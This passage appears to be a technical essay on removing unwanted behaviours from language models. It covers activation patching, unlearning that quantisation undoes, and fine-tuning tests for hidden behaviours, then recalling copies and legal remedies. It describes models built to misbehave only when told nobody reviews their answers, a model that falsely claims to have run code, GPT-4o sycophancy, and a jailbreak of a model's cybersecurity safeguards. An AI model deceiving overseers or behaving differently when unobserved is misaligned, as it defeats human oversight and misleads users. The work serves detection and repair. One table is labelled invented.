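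A small experiment in 2026 replaced a model's internal activity instead of disabling it. The researcher took a version of Qwen2.5-7B with an adapter that made it give bad medical advice, and divided the network into 1,008 units, including 784 attention heads, the separate parts that make up a layer's attention. For each question, the software ran this model alongside its base model and overwrote the activity of the chosen units with that of the same units in the base.

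To choose the units, the researcher individually tested the 200 that the adapter had changed most. The researcher then added the most promising ones to a set one at a time, keeping each only if it improved the medical answers without moving a science score too far. The final set contained 17 attention heads. A language model then judged answers to 36 new questions without being told which version had written them.

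| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad-advice model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| With 17 heads replaced | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| With three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| With a system prompt asking for caution | 10 | 3 | 23 |

Replacing 17 heads made the bad model almost as safe as its base. It gave 27 safe answers out of 36, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 86%, and the search was run only once. On a similar Llama model, the method raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the base, but only after the researcher loosened one of the search's limits.

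This is also not yet a practical repair, because it requires running both models for every answer. Anyone who has the base model and a separate adapter can detach the adapter instead. Replacing a few heads would be more useful if it kept the good behaviour an adapter had learned, but this adapter had learned only bad advice, so the experiment couldn't test that.

The units that the adapter had changed most were not the ones that mattered most for the answers, so an operator can't assume that the most heavily changed weights are the right ones to edit. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained models with 31 million parameters on invented facts, which let them check what else an edit had damaged. Replacing internal activity was of limited use for deciding which layers to edit. Editing only some layers often worked better than editing all of them, but the best choice depended on the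 method and the size of the change.

Iofinova and Alistarh also found it hard to make a model forget a whole relationship, such as where everybody works, without severely damaging the rest of the model. A habit that appears across many subjects may likewise be harder to edit out than one wrong fact.

### Retraining without the responsible data

The strongest evidence for retraining comes from *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One of the test models had learned the text of the Harry Potter novels during fine-tuning. When the researchers gave it the start of a passage, its continuation scored 99.8 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. A model fine-tuned without the novels scored 14.3, and 13.6 after 4-bit quantisation. Its scores are above zero because any plausible continuation shares some words with the real one.

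The retrained model also scored higher on related material it was supposed to keep, 74.5 against 66.9. But Zhang and colleagues had to repeat only the fine-tuning. If a behaviour came from a model's original training, repeating that training could cost far too much.

The operator also has to know which data caused the behaviour. OpenAI could filter creature words out of its training data because it knew what to search for. A word filter would have missed the number sequences that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

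### How quantisation can undo a repair

Rounding weights during quantisation can erase a repair, just as it can erase a merged adapter's update. With a rounding step of 0.1, an original weight of 0.412 and an edited weight of 0.431 both become 0.4, so the quantised file does not contain that edit.

The same change can survive elsewhere. Moving a weight from 0.440 to 0.459 also adds 0.019, but it crosses the boundary at 0.45, so the rounded value goes from 0.4 to 0.5. If the original weights lie evenly between the boundaries, the chance that a change smaller than one step survives is

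P = size of change / step = 0.019 / 0.1 = 19%

The weights that cross a rounding boundary move by 0.1, about five times the intended change of 0.019. The quantised model therefore gets only part of the edit, and that part is exaggerated. At 8 bits, the step would be about 16 times smaller, or 0.006, so a change of 0.019 would always alter the stored weight.

Unlearning usually changes a model's weights only slightly because developers want to protect its other abilities. Zhang and colleagues point out that common unlearning tests use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3 8B's original training used up to 0.0003.

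They measured the consequences in several models. In their best-known example, they applied gradient ascent to the Harry Potter model, with a term that kept its predictions on other text close to the original model's. The overlap score fell from 99.8 to 13.0. It was 12.4 in an 8-bit copy of the resulting model, but rose to 75.6 in a 4-bit copy.

Zhang and colleagues describe this as the model retaining 13% of its knowledge before quantisation and about 89% after. The 89% appears to compare 75.6 with the quantised original's score of 85.3; compared with the full-precision original, the figure is 76%. The 13% is also misleading, because a model that had never trained on the novels scored 14.3. An auditor who tested the model only at full precision would have seen no sign that it remembered the text.

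Other scores support the rounding explanation, because they show that quantisation made the unlearned model and the original behave much alike. On questions about the novels, the 4-bit unlearned model scored 34.6 and the 4-bit original 36.8. On questions about the material to keep, they scored 51.3 and 50.5. In a separate test with news articles, two more advanced 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also brought back forgotten material.

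### Unlearning that survives quantisation

Zhang and colleagues proposed a remedy called SURE, which uses a higher learning rate but changes only the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text. It lowered the 4-bit overlap score from 75.6 to 16.4. The score for material the model should retain also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

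Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, simulate rounding during unlearning for the weights that matter much more for the text to forget than for the text to keep. Simulating it for about 0.1% of the weights was enough. They also update only layers chosen by a similar comparison. The table shows scores on questions about news articles. All three unlearning methods in it are based on gradient ascent.

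| Model | To forget, full precision | To forget, 4-bit | To keep, full precision | To keep, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuned without the articles | 33.1 | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Ordinary unlearning | 27.1 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
| SURE | – | 34.6 | – | 32.5 |
| Simulated rounding, selected layers | – | 33.0 | – | 38.9 |

After ordinary unlearning, quantisation restored both useful and unwanted knowledge. With simulated rounding, the 4-bit model had no more knowledge of the articles than a model that had never trained on them. It still reproduced more of their wording, with an overlap score of 22.2 against 18.5, and it had lost more of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

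Wang and colleagues explain the failure differently. They argue that ordinary unlearning leaves the model in a narrow region where it forgets, so even a small change to the weights can push it out. If so, random noise as large as the rounding error should also bring the knowledge back, whereas it should do less if rounding works by returning weights to their original values. Kaya's comparison of rounding with random noise, which tested refusals, could help distinguish between these explanations.

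Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also concentrate the changes in a few layers. They report that their method moved 5.6% of the edited weights by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with less than 1% for two ordinary methods. But they also report a median change of 1.18 half-steps for their method. If both figures describe the same weights, they conflict, because that median would mean over half of the weights had moved at least half a step.

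The new method showed a modest benefit in tests. The original model scored 58.0 out of 100 for reproducing the unwanted text. The new method lowered this to 12.4 at full precision, but the 4-bit copy scored 24.4. A version of SURE scored 24.2 at 4 bits, so the new method removed no more of the text, although it kept slightly more useful knowledge (20.4 against 18.0).

Another approach is to unlearn with an adapter, merge it into the model's weights and then quantise. Adapters tolerate higher learning rates, so the changes may be large enough to survive quantisation. In *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026), a model with one such adapter scored zero on questions about the Harry Potter novels both before and after 4-bit quantisation.

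That doesn't show that the adapter prevented a recovery, because the corresponding model without an adapter didn't recover either. Its score fell from 34.6 to 23.6 when Abitante and colleagues quantised it. On the news articles, the same adapter method barely worked even at full precision, scoring 60.1 against the original model's 63.7.

Two other methods from 2026 also did well in their developers' tests. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports little memorisation of the news articles or the books after quantisation to 4 bits. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of usefulness at 4. Most of this research concerns memorised text and facts, so an operator who wants to remove a habit or a tone can't assume that the same methods will work. Whatever the operator is removing, they have to test the quantised file itself.

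### Measuring how near the surface a behaviour remains

One way to check for suppression is to train the repaired model on examples of the behaviour and see how readily it returns. But a large model can learn many behaviours from a few hundred examples, so even a clean model might fail this test. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, deal with this by allowing only a small part of the model to change:

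1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour.
2. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable numbers, such as 5%. For larger models, these are the numbers in an adapter.
3. Train the model on the examples, usually for 100 steps, changing only the chosen numbers.
4. Have another language model score how strongly the behaviour shows in answers to new prompts.
5. Repeat the training with all the numbers free to change, and calculate

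R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all

If R is near 1, a small adjustment was enough to bring out the behaviour almost fully. If R is near 0, the model needed much more freedom to learn it.

R means little without controls, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. Kane and colleagues therefore use control models, which are similar models without the behaviour, and control behaviours, which the tested model isn't known to have.

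They tried the method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. Their ordinary test prompts showed no sign of this, and other researchers had found it only through a large automated search for prompts. That search had found no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, so they used those two behaviours as controls. With 5% of the adapter's numbers free to change, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for both controls.

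A more controlled test used five versions of Qwen3-8B built to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers. Each was paired with a control model that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompt attack failed to distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls, but training 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs.

A low score still doesn't prove that a behaviour is absent. One of the five versions had learned to leave long tasks unfinished, yet it struggled to relearn this with 5% of its weights, as the other versions did. The best fraction also varies, so the auditor should test several. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B needed 15% to 25% of the adapter's numbers to fully show its known tendency to express distress, but in another, 5% was enough.

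Kane and colleagues developed the method to find hidden behaviours, not to check repairs, and they haven't established how often it gives false alarms or misses hidden behaviours. The obvious way to test a repair is to compare the faulty model, the repaired model and one that never had the behaviour. The results in the table are invented.

| Model | Score after training 5% | Score after training all | R |
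|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 72 | 80 | 0.90 |
| Repaired | 56 | 80 | 0.70 |
| Never had the behaviour | 8 | 80 | 0.10 |

If the repaired model passes every prompt test but relearns the behaviour almost as readily as the faulty model, the repair probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it. The auditor should also train the repaired model on an unrelated behaviour, to check whether the repair made it quicker to learn anything.

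### A plan for testing the repair

Each test should compare the same three models. The auditor should keep some prompts out of the repair so that the model can't pass by learning the test.

| Test | What to run | What it suggests if the behaviour returns |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | Inputs that produced the behaviour, with the original settings | The repair failed |
| Reworded prompts | Paraphrases, other formats, translations and role-play | The repair covers only familiar wording |
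| Each precision in use | The same inputs on every quantised file | Rounding undid the edit |
| Brief retraining | A short fine-tune on other data, then limited-parameter fine-tuning | The behaviour is still near the surface |
| Internal probes | The model's activity along a direction linked to the behaviour | A trace remains, which may or may not affect answers |

The test prompts need to be varied. When Ranjan and colleagues tested their own repaired model, it gave the forgotten answer to 8.7% of the original questions, 10.3% of paraphrased questions and 11.6% of jailbreak prompts. Translated prompts are also worth including because Iofinova and Alistarh cite work by Kotha and colleagues that used them to recover supposedly unlearned knowledge.

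Customers who fine-tune a model for their own purposes, even briefly, may unintentionally restore a behaviour that was meant to be removed. Kane and colleagues cite research by Lee and colleagues in which a few steps of fine-tuning brought back behaviour that unlearning had hidden.

Probes can reveal a trace that prompts miss, as they did in the tenth generation of the owl models, but testers should use the model's written answers to judge whether the trace matters. In the medical experiment, adding a "bad advice" direction to the clean model's activity cut its lead for safe answers on a multiple-choice test from 25.1 to −0.2. This overstated the change in behaviour, since 9 of the model's 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before. Adding a random direction of the same size left 12 safe, so general disturbance probably caused much of the fall.

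The auditor should also test ordinary tasks and harmless requests on the same subject as the behaviour, to see what the repair damaged. For example, a model trained not to write abuse should still be able to summarise an abusive message.

How much a failed test matters depends on who will use the weights. If the behaviour returns only after retraining, the repair may be good enough for a hosted service whose operator controls every change to the model. But it is a poor basis for publishing the weights, because anyone who downloads them can fine-tune and quantise them in ways the operator never tested.

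## Removing a behaviour from every copy

Repairing a model's weights produces a new set of files but doesn't change existing copies. Someone has to replace each copy, and who can do that depends on how the developer distributed the model.

| How users get the model | Who can replace copies | Who can only ask | How anyone would know the work is done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer runs it | The developer | Customers | The developer checks its own servers; customers can only compare answers |
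| Several licensed hosts run it | Each host, unless its contract leaves control with the developer | The developer and the customers | Hosts report the hashes of the files they load, and the developer tests every endpoint |
| Anyone can download the weights | Whoever has each copy | The developer | Nobody can know, because no complete list of copies exists |

### Hosted models

A developer that runs its own model can withdraw a version quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with open weights and over 3 million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed.

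Withdrawal takes more coordination when other companies also offer the model. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It objected to recalling a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

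Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, Anthropic planned to re-enable it on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible, so for a while access depended on where a customer had bought it. Repairs could be delayed in the same way. If a cloud host replaced a faulty version a week after the developer did, its customers would get the faulty answers for another week.

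Anthropic left Fable 5's weights unchanged and added a classifier, a program that recognises prompts linked to the jailbreak, to redirect those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but might also flag some legitimate coding requests. This is suppression, and a copy of the weights hosted without the classifier would not have the repair. Anthropic also said Opus 4.8 could find the same software vulnerabilities, so redirecting a request doesn't guarantee a safer answer.

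The developer should also test every endpoint with prompts that used to produce the behaviour, because signed file hashes don't show which files a host's servers are using.

### Released weights

In 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The missed test doesn't mean that the model was toxic, but if it was, deleting the original didn't remove that behaviour from the copies.

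In a similar case, Microsoft released VibeVoice, which turns text into speech, on 25 August 2025. On 5 September Microsoft announced in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it had removed the text-to-speech code because people had used it in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. A day earlier, a developer had published a backup of the code, also called *VibeVoice* (2025), and re-uploaded the weights, including a larger model that Microsoft had deleted from Hugging Face. Some people archive models before anyone withdraws them, as mrfakename does in *backups*, a Hugging Face account with 15 models.

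Another Hugging Face page, also titled *VibeVoice*, hosts a copy of someone else's re-upload. It reproduces Microsoft's original description, including a Microsoft email address and a promise to update the repository if the team learns of undesired behaviour, but Microsoft can't update this repository because it belongs to another user. The person who uploaded *vibevoice-models* says Microsoft's MIT licence, which lets people redistribute the files, still applies to weights already released. If that is right, Microsoft can ask people to delete their copies but can't use copyright to force them to.

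A more recent example is Mage-Flow, an image model that Microsoft released on 22 July 2026 under the same licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). After the official version disappeared from Hugging Face, a user posted *Mage-Flow*, described as an unmodified re-upload, to keep the weights available for research. Another user had made a quantised version, *Mage Flow NVFP4 AJH*, which has its own list of file hashes, so a search for the original files' hashes should find only the re-upload.

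Withdrawing a model can still make it harder to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) identified over 34,000 downloadable models intended to generate images of identifiable people, most of them on the sharing site Civitai. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, and then deleted at least 50,000. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found over 5,000 of them re-uploaded to Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted. More copies may exist on other sites and private computers.

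The uploaders had given these models names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. The reporter used a separate archive site, where people can look up a deleted model by its name, old address or SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face could use the same hashes to find and remove exact copies.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that nobody can roll back an open release. It recommends stopping downloads to slow the model's spread and publishing a safer replacement so that people abandon the old model sooner. The replacement has to be at least as useful as the original, or users will have little reason to switch.

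The developer should also keep the official page online after removing the files. The page can carry a warning, a link to the replacement and the hashes of the faulty files, so that people can check their copies. The developer can then use the tracing methods described earlier to find the most widely used descendants and contact the people responsible for them.

Faults are easier to catch before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a developer gives limited access first, watches for problems and can still change its plans. They also review attempts to prevent harmful behaviour by filtering training data. Filtering seems to have lasting results when it targets whole fields of science, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A developer therefore can't count on filtering to keep an unwanted habit out of every descendant.

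### Measuring progress by traffic

Suppose an operator has patched 380 of 400 deployments of a faulty model, and the remaining 20 handle 30% of the traffic. Users' exposure to the behaviour has fallen by only 70%, even though counting deployments would put the work at 95% complete.

The share of exposure that remains is

E = Σ tᵢ rᵢ(after) / Σ tᵢ rᵢ(before)

where tᵢ is the number of relevant requests that deployment i receives each day and rᵢ is the behaviour's rate there. The 70% figure assumes that the rate was the same everywhere, that the patch removes the behaviour completely and that the list includes every deployment. The table changes one assumption at a time.

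| Situation | Fall in exposure |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 70% |
| The patch removes only 90% of the behaviour | 63% |
| The 20 unpatched deployments had twice the rate of the others | 54% |
| The list missed faulty deployments with a further 25% of the known traffic | 56% |

On average, the unpatched deployments in this example each handle about eight times as much traffic as the patched ones. This could easily happen, because a large customer has more reason to stay on a fixed version and test each update before accepting it. If three of the 20 unpatched deployments handle 24% of the total traffic, patching those three increases the reduction in exposure from 70% to 94%, while the share of deployments patched rises only from 95% to 95.75%.

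The operator should also check that the 380 copies have the patch. If an auditor tests 60 of them at random and finds no faults, as many as 17 could still be faulty at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing the busiest deployments as well as a random sample would cover more of the traffic.

### How a removed behaviour comes back

A deployment can pass every test after a repair and show the behaviour again a month later if an old copy of the faulty component comes back into use.

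| Cause | What happens | How to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A later update fails, and the operator restores a version from before the repair | Remove faulty versions from those the software can restore |
| Cached adapter | The server keeps an adapter in working memory, so replacing the file on disk has no effect | Restart the server and check which adapter it loads |
| Old template | The operator corrects the chat template in the model folder, but a GGUF file contains its own copy | Rebuild every converted file |
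| Restored memory backup | The operator recovers an agent's files after a disk failure, including the entry that caused the behaviour | Clean or delete old backups |
| Pinned older version | A customer's settings request a particular version, so the customer never receives the new one | Contact the customer and set a date for ending the old version |

A cached adapter can bring the behaviour back when the server restarts, if the operator replaced the adapter in working memory but left the old file on disk. If the operator instead replaces only the file and tests it on a fresh server, the test can pass while the live server still has the old adapter loaded. It is safest to test the live server both before and after a restart.

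A rollback can fix a problem, as it did for GPT-4o, but it restores everything in the earlier version, including its faults. If version 5 fixed false refund promises but introduced rude answers, going back to version 4 would stop the rudeness and bring back the false promises. An operator who keeps a list of known faults for each version can see this in advance.

Text can return in the same way, as Grok's retired instructions did, and a generator can add a deleted line back. When the fault is in an agent's memory, the operator also has to rebuild any summaries made from the faulty entry.

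### An order of work

The following order reduces the chance that one step will undo another:

1. Freeze copying. Block new downloads of the faulty version, and pause any automatic jobs that convert it, merge it or include it in backups. Otherwise the list of copies will be out of date before it is finished.
2. List the copies. Search for exact copies by hash and for descendants by other means. For each deployment, record the version of every component, the daily traffic and who has permission to change it.
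3. Replace the faulty component, starting where the most exposure remains. Ask anyone outside the organisation to do the same, and give them the corrected files and the hashes of the faulty ones.
4. Purge caches and backups. Doing this before step 3 would be pointless for many caches, because they would fill up again from the faulty source.
5. Retest the live deployments on the original prompts. Restore a backup on a spare machine as well, to see what it would bring back.
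6. Keep watching. Have the software refuse to load files with the faulty hashes, and rerun a few of the original prompts after every update.

A freeze on backups should be short and apply only to the faulty component, since the operator still needs copies of everything else in case of an accident. If some old backups have to stay, monitoring should continue at least until they expire, because an organisation that keeps backups for 90 days could restore the fault on day 89.

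Blocking files whose hashes match a known faulty copy takes almost no effort, but it stops only exact copies. If another copy shows the behaviour in 5% of its answers, checking 60 of them after each update gives about a 95% chance of catching it.

A developer with several hosts can set a deadline for each step and ask each host for evidence that it has finished. If the weights have been released, the developer can complete these steps only for its own deployments. It should report the copies it has replaced and say plainly that others may exist.

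### What the law can reach

If a copy's owner refuses to replace it, a regulator may be able to insist. In the European Union, the European Commission's *Article 93* covers requests to providers of general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

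These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with providers, and that it can use its formal powers if those discussions fall short. An unwanted behaviour with minor consequences is therefore unlikely to lead to a recall.

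Article 93 applies to the provider, and its wording on restricting supply refers to the Union market. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making a model available on that market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for a fee or for free. The Commission could therefore ask a company to stop offering a free download. But a hobbyist who re-uploads the weights may not be engaged in a commercial activity, and the article provides no way to delete a file from somebody's laptop.

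In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models built on unlawfully obtained data. Mintz (2024), another law firm, quotes two settlements. The 2019 settlement required Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that came "in whole or in part" from Facebook data it had collected illegally. The 2021 settlement gave Everalbum, a photo storage company, 90 days to delete any models developed even partly with illegally collected user data.

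Read literally, the words "in part" cover such a model and any model fine-tuned from it. They would even cover a model that used one unlawfully collected photo among millions of lawful ones. But a settlement binds the company that agreed to it, and someone who had already downloaded the model would not normally be a party.

The orders also depended on where the data came from, not on how the model behaved. They could require a company to delete a harmless model, yet let it keep one that had learned to make false promises from lawful data. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that regulators and litigants have since sought to use the remedy more widely. The FTC itself may be moving the other way. Law360 reports that commissioner Mark Meador said a remedy has to solve the problem. He said this on the day the agency announced a settlement with OkCupid and Match Group that required no deletion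 of data.

The order against Fable 5 relied on export controls. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it an escalation in the use of those controls to limit foreigners' access to advanced models. Anthropic could comply the same day because it controlled access to the model. If it had published the weights, it could not have cut off people who had already downloaded them.

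All of these powers work best on a company that controls its copies and has something to lose. Even then, deletion is hard to prove. A company can show that particular files are gone from particular servers, but an outside inspector can't rule out that an employee kept a copy.

### Keeping or deleting the old weights

Researchers have good reasons to want the old weights. Someone who published results from a withdrawn model needs the same version to reproduce them, because a newer version may give different answers. Casper and colleagues note that the open release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a near-frontier model. The operator also needs the faulty weights to test the repair.

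But somebody could leak, steal or mistakenly load any stored copy. The person in charge of an archive may leave, and their successor may not know why the files are there. Some models also harm people just by being available. A model for making sexual images of a particular woman has little research value to justify the risk to her, and an archive of thousands of such models multiplies that risk.

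Whether to keep a research copy should therefore depend on what harm the behaviour could do. Keeping the weights of a model that overuses the word "goblin" costs little more than the storage. If the weights could cause serious harm, the company could encrypt the copy, keep it on a machine without internet access and let only a few researchers use it. It could also make one person responsible for the copy, log who uses it and set a date for reviewing whether to keep it. If a court or regulator has ordered the company to destroy the model, keeping a private research copy would normally break the order.

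An operator who has to delete a model's weights can still keep some evidence for identifying copies. File hashes can identify exact copies, and nobody can rebuild the model from them. Before deletion, the operator can also save the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts, if it is lawful to keep them. An auditor could use these answers as the reference for Model Equality Testing, to check whether a suspicious service still runs the deleted model. Auditors could no longer use methods that compare the model's internal activity or weights, or tests that need its answers to new prompts.
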